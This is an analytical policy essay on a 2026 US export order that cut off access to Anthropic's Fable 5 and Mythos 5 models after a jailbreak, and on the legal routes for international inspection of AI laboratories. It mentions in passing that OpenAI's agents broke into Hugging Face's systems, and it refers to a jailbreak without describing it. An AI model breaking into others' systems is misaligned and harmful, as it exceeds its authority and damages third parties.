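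On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the key passage from a copy that Bloomberg had seen. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but left its older models on.

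The administration thought the jailbreak was serious. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official told Politico that export control was a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, but he gave no evidence. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak.

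Outsiders can't settle this. Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) pointed out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost all the public information was second-hand, and that much of it came from people with something at stake. He also described the more general disagreement. One side argues that if other models offer the same capability, banning one of them hurts American firms a lot and an adversary very little. The other argues that a government can't recall a capability once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof may act too late. Both arguments are reasonable, but Washington had published no standard for choosing between them, so nobody, including foreign users, could tell in advance which models were at risk.

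Access came back in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the first recipients as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The waiver did not cover Fable 5, although that version had more safeguards. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, and service resumed the next day.

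In his last letter, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for and deal with security risks in its models, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), relaying Reuters, adds that Anthropic was giving selected US government partners more early access to both models. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic had also trained new filters against the reported technique, and CAISI had stress-tested them. Anthropic expected the filters to block more harmless coding requests as well.

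Customers in other countries therefore got Fable 5 back on terms that one company had agreed with one government. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's Dario Amodei at the G7 summit in France while the models were off, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that they didn't discuss the order.

### Did any foreign public body keep access?

The order made no exception for allies. It applied even to partner countries' cyber defenders, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). UK AISI had tested Fable's safeguards only weeks earlier, but the ban covered its foreign staff like any other foreign users. No published account shows that UK AISI, or any other foreign public body, kept access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 after 12 June. Probably none did, because Anthropic had turned the models off for everybody and the waiver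 of 26 June went first to American organisations.

The only uncertainty is whether UK AISI could still use an older model, Mythos Preview, after the order. Anthropic had earlier given that model to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, and The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some of them could still use it. The article doesn't mention UK AISI.

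Foreign testers also had trouble getting access after the order ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first letting UK AISI test it, although similar American organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either and began testing the older Mythos 5 only that month, after long talks.

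No export order is known to have applied to Mythos 5.1, so this was apparently Anthropic's own choice. But a company whose best models have just been shut down has reason to avoid displeasing the US government, and officials can sometimes get access restricted without an order. On 26 June, the day of the partial waiver, another developer released its new models only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told the government who they were, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A foreign evaluator left out of such a group would have no order to challenge.

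### How export law reaches a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department exercises this authority mainly through a list, which exporters use to check whether they need a licence to send a product to a particular destination. In June 2026, no entry for model weights was in force. The Biden administration had included one in its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

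Lutnick therefore used an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter takes effect at once, and the department doesn't have to publish it or consult anyone first. Commerce had sent such letters to Nvidia about chips bound for China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer (2026).

The letter to Anthropic rested on two provisions. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this section. The other is a regulation against diverting technology to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That makes it an odd basis for a ban that also applied to Canadians and Japanese. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for a worldwide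 licence requirement on these grounds.

The ban on foreigners inside the United States relied on the concept of a "deemed export". If a German engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in San Francisco, American law treats this as an export to Germany. The rule exempts US citizens and permanent residents. It applies to institutions as well as individuals, because the export regulations define a "foreign person" to include foreign governments and international organisations. An international AI body would therefore be a foreign person even if its headquarters were in New York.

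Lawyers disagree about whether using a model remotely is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't. Export regulations restrict the "release" of technology, and a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under the law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

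The government could reply in two ways. Commerce could argue that enough access to a model amounts to a transfer of its technology, since Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories copy its models' abilities by distillation. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. Commerce could instead argue that a model's answers are technology when they contain information needed to build or use a cyber weapon. This argument is more promising, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular kinds of answer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible, but he too thinks it far from clear that remote use is an export.

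These doubts help ordinary customers more than they would help an inspector. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review agree that the weights are the clearest case of controllable technology. An evaluator who tests a model through its usual interface could make a fair argument that no export has occurred, but an inspector who wants to open the weight files would have a much weaker case.

No court is known to have ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel it, according to The Next Web (2026). Lutnick lifted the order a week later. Such cases are hard to bring because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary judicial review of government agencies, so a challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A challenge could still succeed. In August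 a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and held that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But that case concerned a different power, so it doesn't settle how a court would rule on an export order.

Anthropic disagreed with the untested order but obeyed it within hours, because disobedience risked prosecution. A testing agreement with a foreign institute would have given the company no defence. A foreign law would not have solved the problem either. The EU's AI Office has a statutory power to evaluate general-purpose models, but the power took effect only in August 2026. If it had applied in June and the office had asked for Fable 5, Anthropic would have had to defy either the EU or the United States, where its executives live.

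The order is weaker evidence that Washington would keep an allied evaluator out for long. It wasn't aimed at evaluators, and nobody has reported that one applied for a licence and was refused. American customers also lost access to the models, and Rozenshtein thinks a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. Both gave the government a reason to settle quickly. That reason would be weaker if developers learned to check nationality, because a future order could then cut off only foreigners.

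### How the United States could consent

After the order, the University of Surrey published advice that other countries should negotiate guarantees of access with the US government instead of relying on commercial contracts. A body with inspection rights would need a particularly strong guarantee. The United States would have to promise access, and American law would have to require companies to provide it.

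A treaty is the most demanding route. The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The Senate can also attach conditions. Its consent usually isn't enough to get inspectors into a private building, because many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The Supreme Court applied that principle in *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008, when it declined to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice that the United States was bound by treaty to obey. An inspection treaty would therefore also need an ordinary law, which the House of Representatives must pass as well as the Senate.

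Congress could instead approve an international agreement by ordinary legislation, as it does for most trade agreements. This takes a simple majority in each house, although opponents in the Senate can usually insist on 60 votes to end debate. One act could both approve the agreement and give inspectors their powers, so this is probably the more practical route for AI.

The third route is a non-binding commitment by the president or a department. It needs no vote and can be ready in weeks. But a president can't bind private companies by promising something to a foreign government, so inspectors could enter a laboratory only if the developer let them in. The president can also make some binding agreements alone, but these too would usually need support from an existing statute to compel a company to admit inspectors.

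The routes differ much less in how easily a president can leave. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. Members of Congress sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to end a treaty. Later presidents have followed Carter's example. A president can probably also withdraw alone from an agreement approved by ordinary legislation, though this is less settled. Treaties usually require notice, which is 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A non-binding commitment can end in a day, as American participation in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did in May 2018.

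A president can't repeal the law that carries out a treaty, but if that law authorises inspections "under the agreement", it would authorise little once the United States withdrew. Congress could try to stop a president from withdrawing alone. In 2023 it passed a law forbidding any president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It could write the same clause for an AI agreement, though no court has tested the NATO one. A treaty or an act of Congress would mainly give an international body power over unwilling companies for as long as the United States stays in.

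### Foreign inspectors on American soil

The United States already admits international inspectors to nuclear and chemical sites on its territory, but the arrangements for both contain large exceptions.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the United States to accept inspections, because the treaty recognises it as one of five nuclear powers. The United States offered in 1967 to accept them at civilian sites anyway, after states without nuclear weapons complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. In 1998 it also signed an Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which entitles the agency to get more information and visit more places. The Senate consented in 2004, Congress passed the law to implement the protocol in 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009.

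Under the first article of the American protocol, the United States need not apply the protocol where doing so would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to places and information associated with them. Washington decides for itself when this exclusion applies. It can also use managed access, which means letting inspectors in but restricting what they see, for example by covering equipment.

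The exclusion leaves the IAEA something to inspect because the United States can largely separate civilian nuclear sites from military ones. Civilian and military AI would be much harder to separate. A developer can sell versions of the same model to a hospital and to the Pentagon, and may train both in the same data centre. If an AI agreement copied the nuclear exclusion word for word, the government could apply it to almost any frontier laboratory with a defence contract. Negotiators would need a narrower clause, perhaps one that exempted military versions and military users but left the original model open to inspection.

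The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closer precedent, because its inspectors visit private companies. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. Congress passed the implementing act in October 1998, almost eighteen months after the convention took effect. The act had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches.

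Under the act, the government first asks a plant's owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant by showing a judge that it chose the site by a reasonable, neutral method. It doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, which another member state requests because it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal warrant, and the judge must find probable cause. A foreign government's suspicion might not meet that standard, especially if that government won't reveal its intelligence. When an owner refuses, the act therefore makes a challenge inspection harder to carry out than a routine one. This hasn't mattered much so far, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

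The president may also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such general right. Samples that inspectors collect in the United States may not be sent to a laboratory abroad. Other members therefore have to trust analysis done on American soil, and they can cite the American rules if they want similar exemptions. Critics have long said that this weakens the convention. But the exemptions helped to get the act through a sceptical Congress, and inspectors have visited American chemical plants regularly since 2000. An AI body would probably face the same bargain, in which the United States accepts inspections in return for exemptions.

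The rule on samples would matter even more for AI. A few grams of a chemical can show whether a plant is making something forbidden without enabling anyone to copy the plant, whereas a copy of a model's weights is the whole product, and whoever steals it can run the model. An American rule that weights never leave the country would therefore be reasonable. Such a rule would be harder to justify for records of a training run, because an inspector may need to compare them with records from another country.

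The chemical-weapons act also lets a company claim damages from the US government if an inspector reveals its trade secrets. AI developers might like a similar provision. The damages for a frontier model could be enormous, so Congress might cap them, but without some promise of compensation developers would have a strong reason to fight every inspection.

### An inspector in California

Suppose a Japanese engineer at an international AI body asks to examine the weights of an unreleased model, which a San Francisco developer runs on machines rented from a cloud company. The engineer needs several permissions.

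| Permission | Who can refuse it | What an agreement and a US law could change |
|---|---|---|
| A visa and entry to the country | The State Department, border officers, the president | Oblige the United States to admit inspectors it has accepted, while letting it reject individuals |
| Entry to the laboratory and access to the model | The developer | Require the developer to give access |
| A warrant, if the developer refuses | A federal judge | Set the grounds for a warrant, within the limits of the Fourth Amendment |
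| Access to the rented machines | The cloud company | Extend the duty to cloud companies |
| An export licence, if one is required | The Commerce Department | Exempt the body's inspectors from licensing |
| Access to classified or military versions | The Pentagon or another agency that uses them; the president | Narrow the exclusion, though probably not remove it |
| Permission to take the findings abroad and share them | The Commerce Department; the developer, under its contract | Settle in advance which findings may leave |

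If the developer invites the engineer, no warrant or treaty is necessary. The engineer needs a visa, the cloud company has to cooperate, and Commerce must not object. Since the government dropped the Biden rule on weights, the developer probably doesn't need a licence to show most models to a Japanese citizen. But Lutnick's letter shows how quickly this can change. If Commerce sends a similar letter after the engineer has left for the United States, the developer has to cancel the visit or break the law.

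If the developer doesn't want the engineer there, the inspection depends almost entirely on Congress, because no judge can issue the warrant without a law that allows it. If Congress passed one, the government would first ask the developer for consent, then go to court. The president could probably still stop the inspection on national-security grounds. The body would have a legal right of access, but the American government would exercise it on the body's behalf.

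Export controls are the easiest obstacle to remove. American regulations already contain a licence exception for certain exports to the IAEA and for official inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for an AI body without Congress, but it could withdraw the exception the same way, and a letter to one company might override it. An exception written into the act that approved the agreement would be safer.

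An engineer allowed to see the weights may also need separate permission to share what she learns. Sending technical details to the body's office in Geneva is another export. If a colleague there shows them to someone from a third country, American law can treat this as a deemed re-export and require permission again. An international body can't work normally if what its staff may know depends on their nationality. Hiring only Americans to examine the weights would solve the problem inside the laboratory, but sending technical details to Geneva would still be an export.

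The body could avoid much of this by writing a test, having the developer or CAISI run it on American machines, and receiving only the score. The weights would stay where they were, and a score is much less likely than a file of weights to count as controlled technology. But other member states would then have to trust that whoever ran the test had used the right model and reported the result honestly. The engineer could check at least part of this by watching the test in San Francisco, though she would still need the visa and the developer's permission to enter the building.

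## Where the US government and the developers stand

The US government could remove most of the legal obstacles a foreign inspector would face in California, but it doesn't want to. The Trump administration rejects any international body with authority over AI, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the United Nations for more international cooperation. The disagreement matters because the companies can give an international body some, but not all, of what it needs without the government's help.

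### The American case against global governance

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has made the case against global AI governance most often. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said at a summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, shortly before leaders there were due to issue a joint statement, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that AI can't lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies and central control. In the same speech, published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he objected that a focus on speculative risks entrenches the leading companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

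He also offered those countries American support, including volunteer technical experts and finance through the World Bank and two US agencies, according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He said that no state can build every part of AI for itself, so real sovereignty means owning and using the best available technology for the good of its people. The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that he contrasted this with the Biden administration's export rule, which had put India in a second tier of partners.

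Trump took the same line at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, rejecting what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that he compared warnings about AI to earlier warnings about climate change. Trump also said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle AI's growth, though the Justice Department would watch it closely.

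Kratsios gave a fuller argument at the Security Council the next day. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He said America's elected representatives would legislate for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people. He listed what Washington had already done, including testing new models with the developers and setting up clearing houses for cybersecurity flaws. Because of these steps, he saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures.

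The US government does accept some international contact. Kratsios supported dialogue as long as it did not "drift towards global governance", according to News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026), and that same week American officials were discussing a system for reporting AI incidents with China. This position predates the incidents of summer 2026. Kratsios told the Security Council much the same in September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, and the United States later voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI.

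The argument about accountability is serious. American voters can remove a Congress that regulates badly, but they can't remove officials in Geneva. A treaty would bind the United States only with its consent, but Kratsios was worried about drift, which can happen without consent. FATF's rules have already spread to many states that never joined it. If enough large markets adopted an international body's standard, American developers might have to follow rules that no American legislator had approved.

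His advice that others should legislate for their own people is harder to accept. Brazilian law can't give inspectors access to a laboratory in California, but a serious accident there could still harm Brazilians. The states that ask for an international body mostly do so because their own laws can't give them that access.

The complaint about bureaucracy has some historical support. The American nuclear inspection protocol took more than ten years to come into force, and a frontier model is out of date in less than a year. However, much of that delay was in Washington. A body that could revise its technical tests without seeking approval from national parliaments again would be much faster, but the objection about accountability would apply to it more strongly.

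Whether rules entrench incumbents depends on whom they cover. A rule for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model would not affect a start-up in Nairobi, but a licence requirement for anyone who adapts an open-weight model might put it out of business. This is a good reason to write narrow rules but a much weaker reason to have no international body, especially since the order of June 2026 cut developing countries off from two leading models overnight without any global bureaucracy. Some of the risks are also less speculative than when Kratsios spoke in New Delhi. By September the Security Council could hear from a co-founder of Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had broken into. Catastrophe on the scale that the developers themselves describe is still a prediction.

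### How Washington shapes what others agree

The simplest way for the United States to resist an international AI agreement is to refuse to sign it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing AI with regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement. Dozens of other governments signed, so the US refusal made the statement less important but did not stop it. Refusal is much more powerful at the Security Council, the only UN organ that can impose obligations on every member state, because the United States has a veto there.

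The US government can also offer other governments its own text. At the New Delhi summit it promoted the Pax Silica Declaration, which concerns the supply of chips and other hardware, and signed an AI partnership with India. Boston Global Forum quotes the promise of an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship". A government can sign both an American text and one about safety, but ministers who want to avoid a dispute with Washington can point to the American one when asked what they are doing about AI.

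In 2026 the United States has a third method, because it chairs the G20, the group of large economies. The chair sends the invitations, picks the topics and usually writes the first draft. Washington excluded South Africa from this year's meetings and invited Poland as a guest. SABC News' *Russia challenges US over South Africa's exclusion from G20* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, objected that a host has no right to exclude a member, but South Africa remained excluded. Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* reports that the main topics of the leaders' summit in December are deregulation, energy security and new technology, and that the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have not been invited.

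The G20's chair still can't make the other members agree. *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, an article from The Rio Times' automated newsroom, reports that the foreign ministers failed to settle on a joint text in Atlanta in October, and that the United States, as chair, published a statement that doesn't bind the other members. Britain takes over the chair next year and plans to put AI at the centre of its presidency, although any joint text it proposes will need American agreement.

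### The Carolina Principles

The United States got its joint text on AI policy at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Before the meeting, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, cites Reuters for this and adds that Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

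The published text of the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) doesn't mention AI by name and contains no clause against creating regulatory bodies for it. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* and a Greek trade outlet both reported that the principles call on members to avoid creating such bodies, which made it look as if Washington had got its way.

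The ministers agreed on 24 aims, grouped under research, commercialisation and adoption. Most have little to do with regulators. Governments are to fund basic research, simplify grant applications, provide places to test new products and buy some of those products. The aims closest to the American request concern adoption. The ministers want governments to apply each sector's existing rules "where appropriate", write new rules only for problems that existing law can't handle, and consider what people lose when a useful technology arrives late.

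The preamble calls on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", while allowing for "engagement in international discussions". Elsewhere the ministers support voluntary international cooperation and international technical standards. The G20 ministers do discuss AI in a longer statement issued with the principles, affirming that consumers will decide through free competition which models best meet their needs. That statement has no clause against new bodies either.

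Nobody has published the drafts, so it isn't clear whether the United States dropped its request or other members negotiated it away. A government that endorsed the principles can create a national AI regulator or join an international testing body without contradicting them. It would have more trouble defending a body with compulsory powers, because opponents could quote the sentence on sovereignty. Stan expected this kind of effect, arguing that G20 language becomes a reference point for national governments even though it isn't binding.

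Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We had all 20 countries agree," according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). China and Russia were among them. His count is imprecise, since the G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and South Africa was almost certainly absent. The ministers describe themselves more carefully as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

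Agreement was this broad partly because the text requires little of anyone. The EU, for example, could accept the Carolina Principles and keep its AI Act. The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen backed more innovation but warned of attacks by uncontrolled models and wanted close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026).

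As of 4 December 2026, the G20's leaders had not yet adopted the principles. Their summit is due on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. Adoption would give the principles more prestige, but they would remain non-binding.

### What the developers ask for

Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke at both the G20 meeting and the Security Council. Reports of what he wanted at Chapel Hill differ. A Bloomberg story in Business Standard lists him with Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among the executives who supported a hands-off approach to regulation. InfoCom reports that he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind raised the need for international standards and oversight because of cyberattacks and other dangers. Both reports could be accurate, since an executive can want few rules for ordinary AI products and international oversight of the most dangerous models. Each report may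 cover only one of these positions.

Three weeks later Altman told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He said that governments accountable to their people should shape those decisions, and that this would require cooperation at the international level. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) also quotes his warning that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and his promise of a middle path between blind optimism and "doomerism". Reports of the speech contain no design for an international body and no particular power that he wanted one to have.

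Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who spoke by video, made more specific requests. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger systems of evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. An international body could start work on the standards with little more than the companies' cooperation, but verification would require legal access to American laboratories, which Kratsios did not intend to offer.

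Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to the Indian news agency ANI, it proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

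Other companies see less need for any of this. At Chapel Hill, Huang advised governments to "regulate practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm, and to leave each company responsible for developing the technology safely. His advice matches his commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that a slowdown would affect. Mark Zuckerberg suggested on 15 September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

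Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models came with more restrictions. He worried that if international rules made such models harder to obtain, defenders would suffer too.

### Why would a developer want an international body?

One possible reason is that a developer can't afford to slow down alone. Suppose two developers each value the outcome at 5 if both race and 7 if both slow down, because slowing down makes an accident less likely. If only one of them slows down, it gets 2 and the other gets 9. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 5, although both would prefer 7. An outside body that could check that everyone had slowed down would solve their problem. (The numbers are invented, and the argument fails if a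 developer fears an accident so much that it would slow down whatever its rivals did.)

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council that the race between AI companies is "not a law of nature" and results from their own choices, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He's right that nobody forces a company to race, and Meta's delay shows that one company can hold back one model. But delaying a release sets a company back much less than slowing its research does, and slowing its research for a year would not change the danger from its rivals' models.

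The less flattering explanation is that rules would hurt the developers' smaller rivals more. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. A safety test that costs $20 million would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could bankrupt a company with 50 employees. On this account, warnings about human extinction are also useful marketing, because they imply the product is extraordinarily powerful.

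A company would give the same speeches under either explanation, so its behaviour would be more informative, especially the details of the rules it lobbies for. A developer that fears a race should want rules that bind the largest companies first, itself included, and be content to exempt anyone far behind the frontier. It should welcome inspectors who can check its promises and delay its best model. A developer that wants protection would prefer a licensing rule for everybody, based on procedures it already follows, and would resist inspection of its laboratories. It would also lobby against all open-weight models, even those far too weak to be dangerous.

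The developers' actions so far fit the first explanation somewhat better, at least in Anthropic's case. Amodei took the one step that loses a company little ground to competitors, but made slowing down, which would lose it more, depend on others. His requests at the UN concern biological weapons and loss of control, which for now are mainly problems for companies with frontier models. OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. In November it gave outside evaluators less access than Altman had promised in September, although the promised access would hardly have made it lose the race.

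Meta's opposition doesn't show whether the leaders proposed a slowdown out of fear or out of self-interest, because a slowdown that froze the present ranking would be bad for any company trying to catch up in either case. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have had a simpler motive. Both were planning to sell shares to the public, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Sound The Alarm On AI Risks At UN*, and a company planning to do so has good reason to look responsible after a summer of accidents.

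An international body needs to know when Altman and Amodei would stop supporting it, but it doesn't need to know what they really think. If they fear a race, they will probably withdraw if a serious competitor stays outside, so the body needs wide coverage, including China. If they want protection from rivals, they will support the body until it starts inspecting their companies.

### What companies can agree without Washington

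A single developer can decide on its own to open its models and staff to an international body's evaluators, report accidents, pay for research and delay a release. It could also sign a contract with penalties for breaking these promises, which would be worth more than a speech because it would still bind the company under a later chief executive. The US government could still interrupt the evaluators' access with an export order, as it did in June, and the contract would probably excuse the company for obeying.

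Antitrust law makes agreements between developers more difficult. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies and executives who break it can face criminal charges, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to release no more than one major model a year would restrict what two competitors sell, and courts treat that kind of agreement most severely.

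Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous to allow. If an industry needs protection from competition, Congress has to provide it. A court might be more lenient towards an agreement to hold back a model until it had passed a particular test, because that would restrict unsafe products more than overall output, but companies that made such an agreement would be taking a legal risk.

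Joint work on technical standards carries less antitrust risk, provided that the process is open and fair. Makers of steel electrical conduit once packed the annual meeting of a private standards association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that they had no immunity from antitrust law. Leading AI developers could expect a similar lawsuit if they wrote a safety test mainly to exclude open-weight competitors.

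| Action | Can developers do it without Washington? |
|---|---|
| Admit evaluators or delay a release, as one company | Yes, subject to export controls |
| Share information about security flaws and accidents | Mostly, if they keep prices and product plans out of it |
| Write common safety tests | Yes, through an open and fair process |
| Lobby governments together for regulation | Yes, courts generally protect this even when rivals would suffer |
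| Agree on a slower pace of development or release | Very risky without legal protection |
| Bind a competitor that refuses to take part | No |

Of Amodei's three steps, the second, coordination on pace, therefore most needs government help. The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter that it doesn't currently intend to challenge a plan, but the letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic, though extending it to a slowdown in AI would be new. Congress could also write an antitrust exemption.

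An international body can't exempt American developers from the Sherman Act, so its recommendation of a six-month pause wouldn't protect them if they agreed among themselves to follow it. Each company could lawfully decide on its own to pause, but it would have no assurance that the others would do the same.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six days after the Security Council met, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

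Trump said he would appoint someone to an oversight role. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in their first embedded evaluators, on terms the companies largely set.

The accord's signatories include all five of the leading Western developers and the main supplier of their chips, an advantage no international body can match at present. The accord has no legal force, but the signatories have some reason to keep their word because they saw in June what an unhappy administration can do to a company's products. That reason also makes the accord depend heavily on one president's interest in it. Voluntary pledges to governments have been slow to produce results before,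 as UK AISI found with OpenAI.

Other governments gain little directly from the accord. They aren't parties to it, so they can't complain if an auditor is too friendly or a company hides a finding. They would benefit if the companies published their auditors' reports or let auditors share them with foreign institutes, and a developer that meant what it said at the Security Council could offer to do this now. Controls, auditors and board committees raise few antitrust problems because they don't limit what anyone sells. A joint slowdown would immediately raise such problems, and Trump's signature on the accord doesn't exempt the six companies from the Sherman Act.

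## What happened to other agreements when the United States or leading firms held back

Six international agreements in other fields also needed something from a government or an industry that didn't want to provide it, and their results varied widely. One almost ended production of the chemicals it was meant to control, while another has still not taken effect after thirty years.

### Who can stop a treaty from starting

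A treaty usually takes effect once enough states have ratified it. Its drafters decide what counts as enough, and they can accidentally give a reluctant state a veto.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions between 2008 and 2012. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1%. Before the negotiations ended, the Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that spared developing countries new commitments or seriously harmed the American economy. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001.

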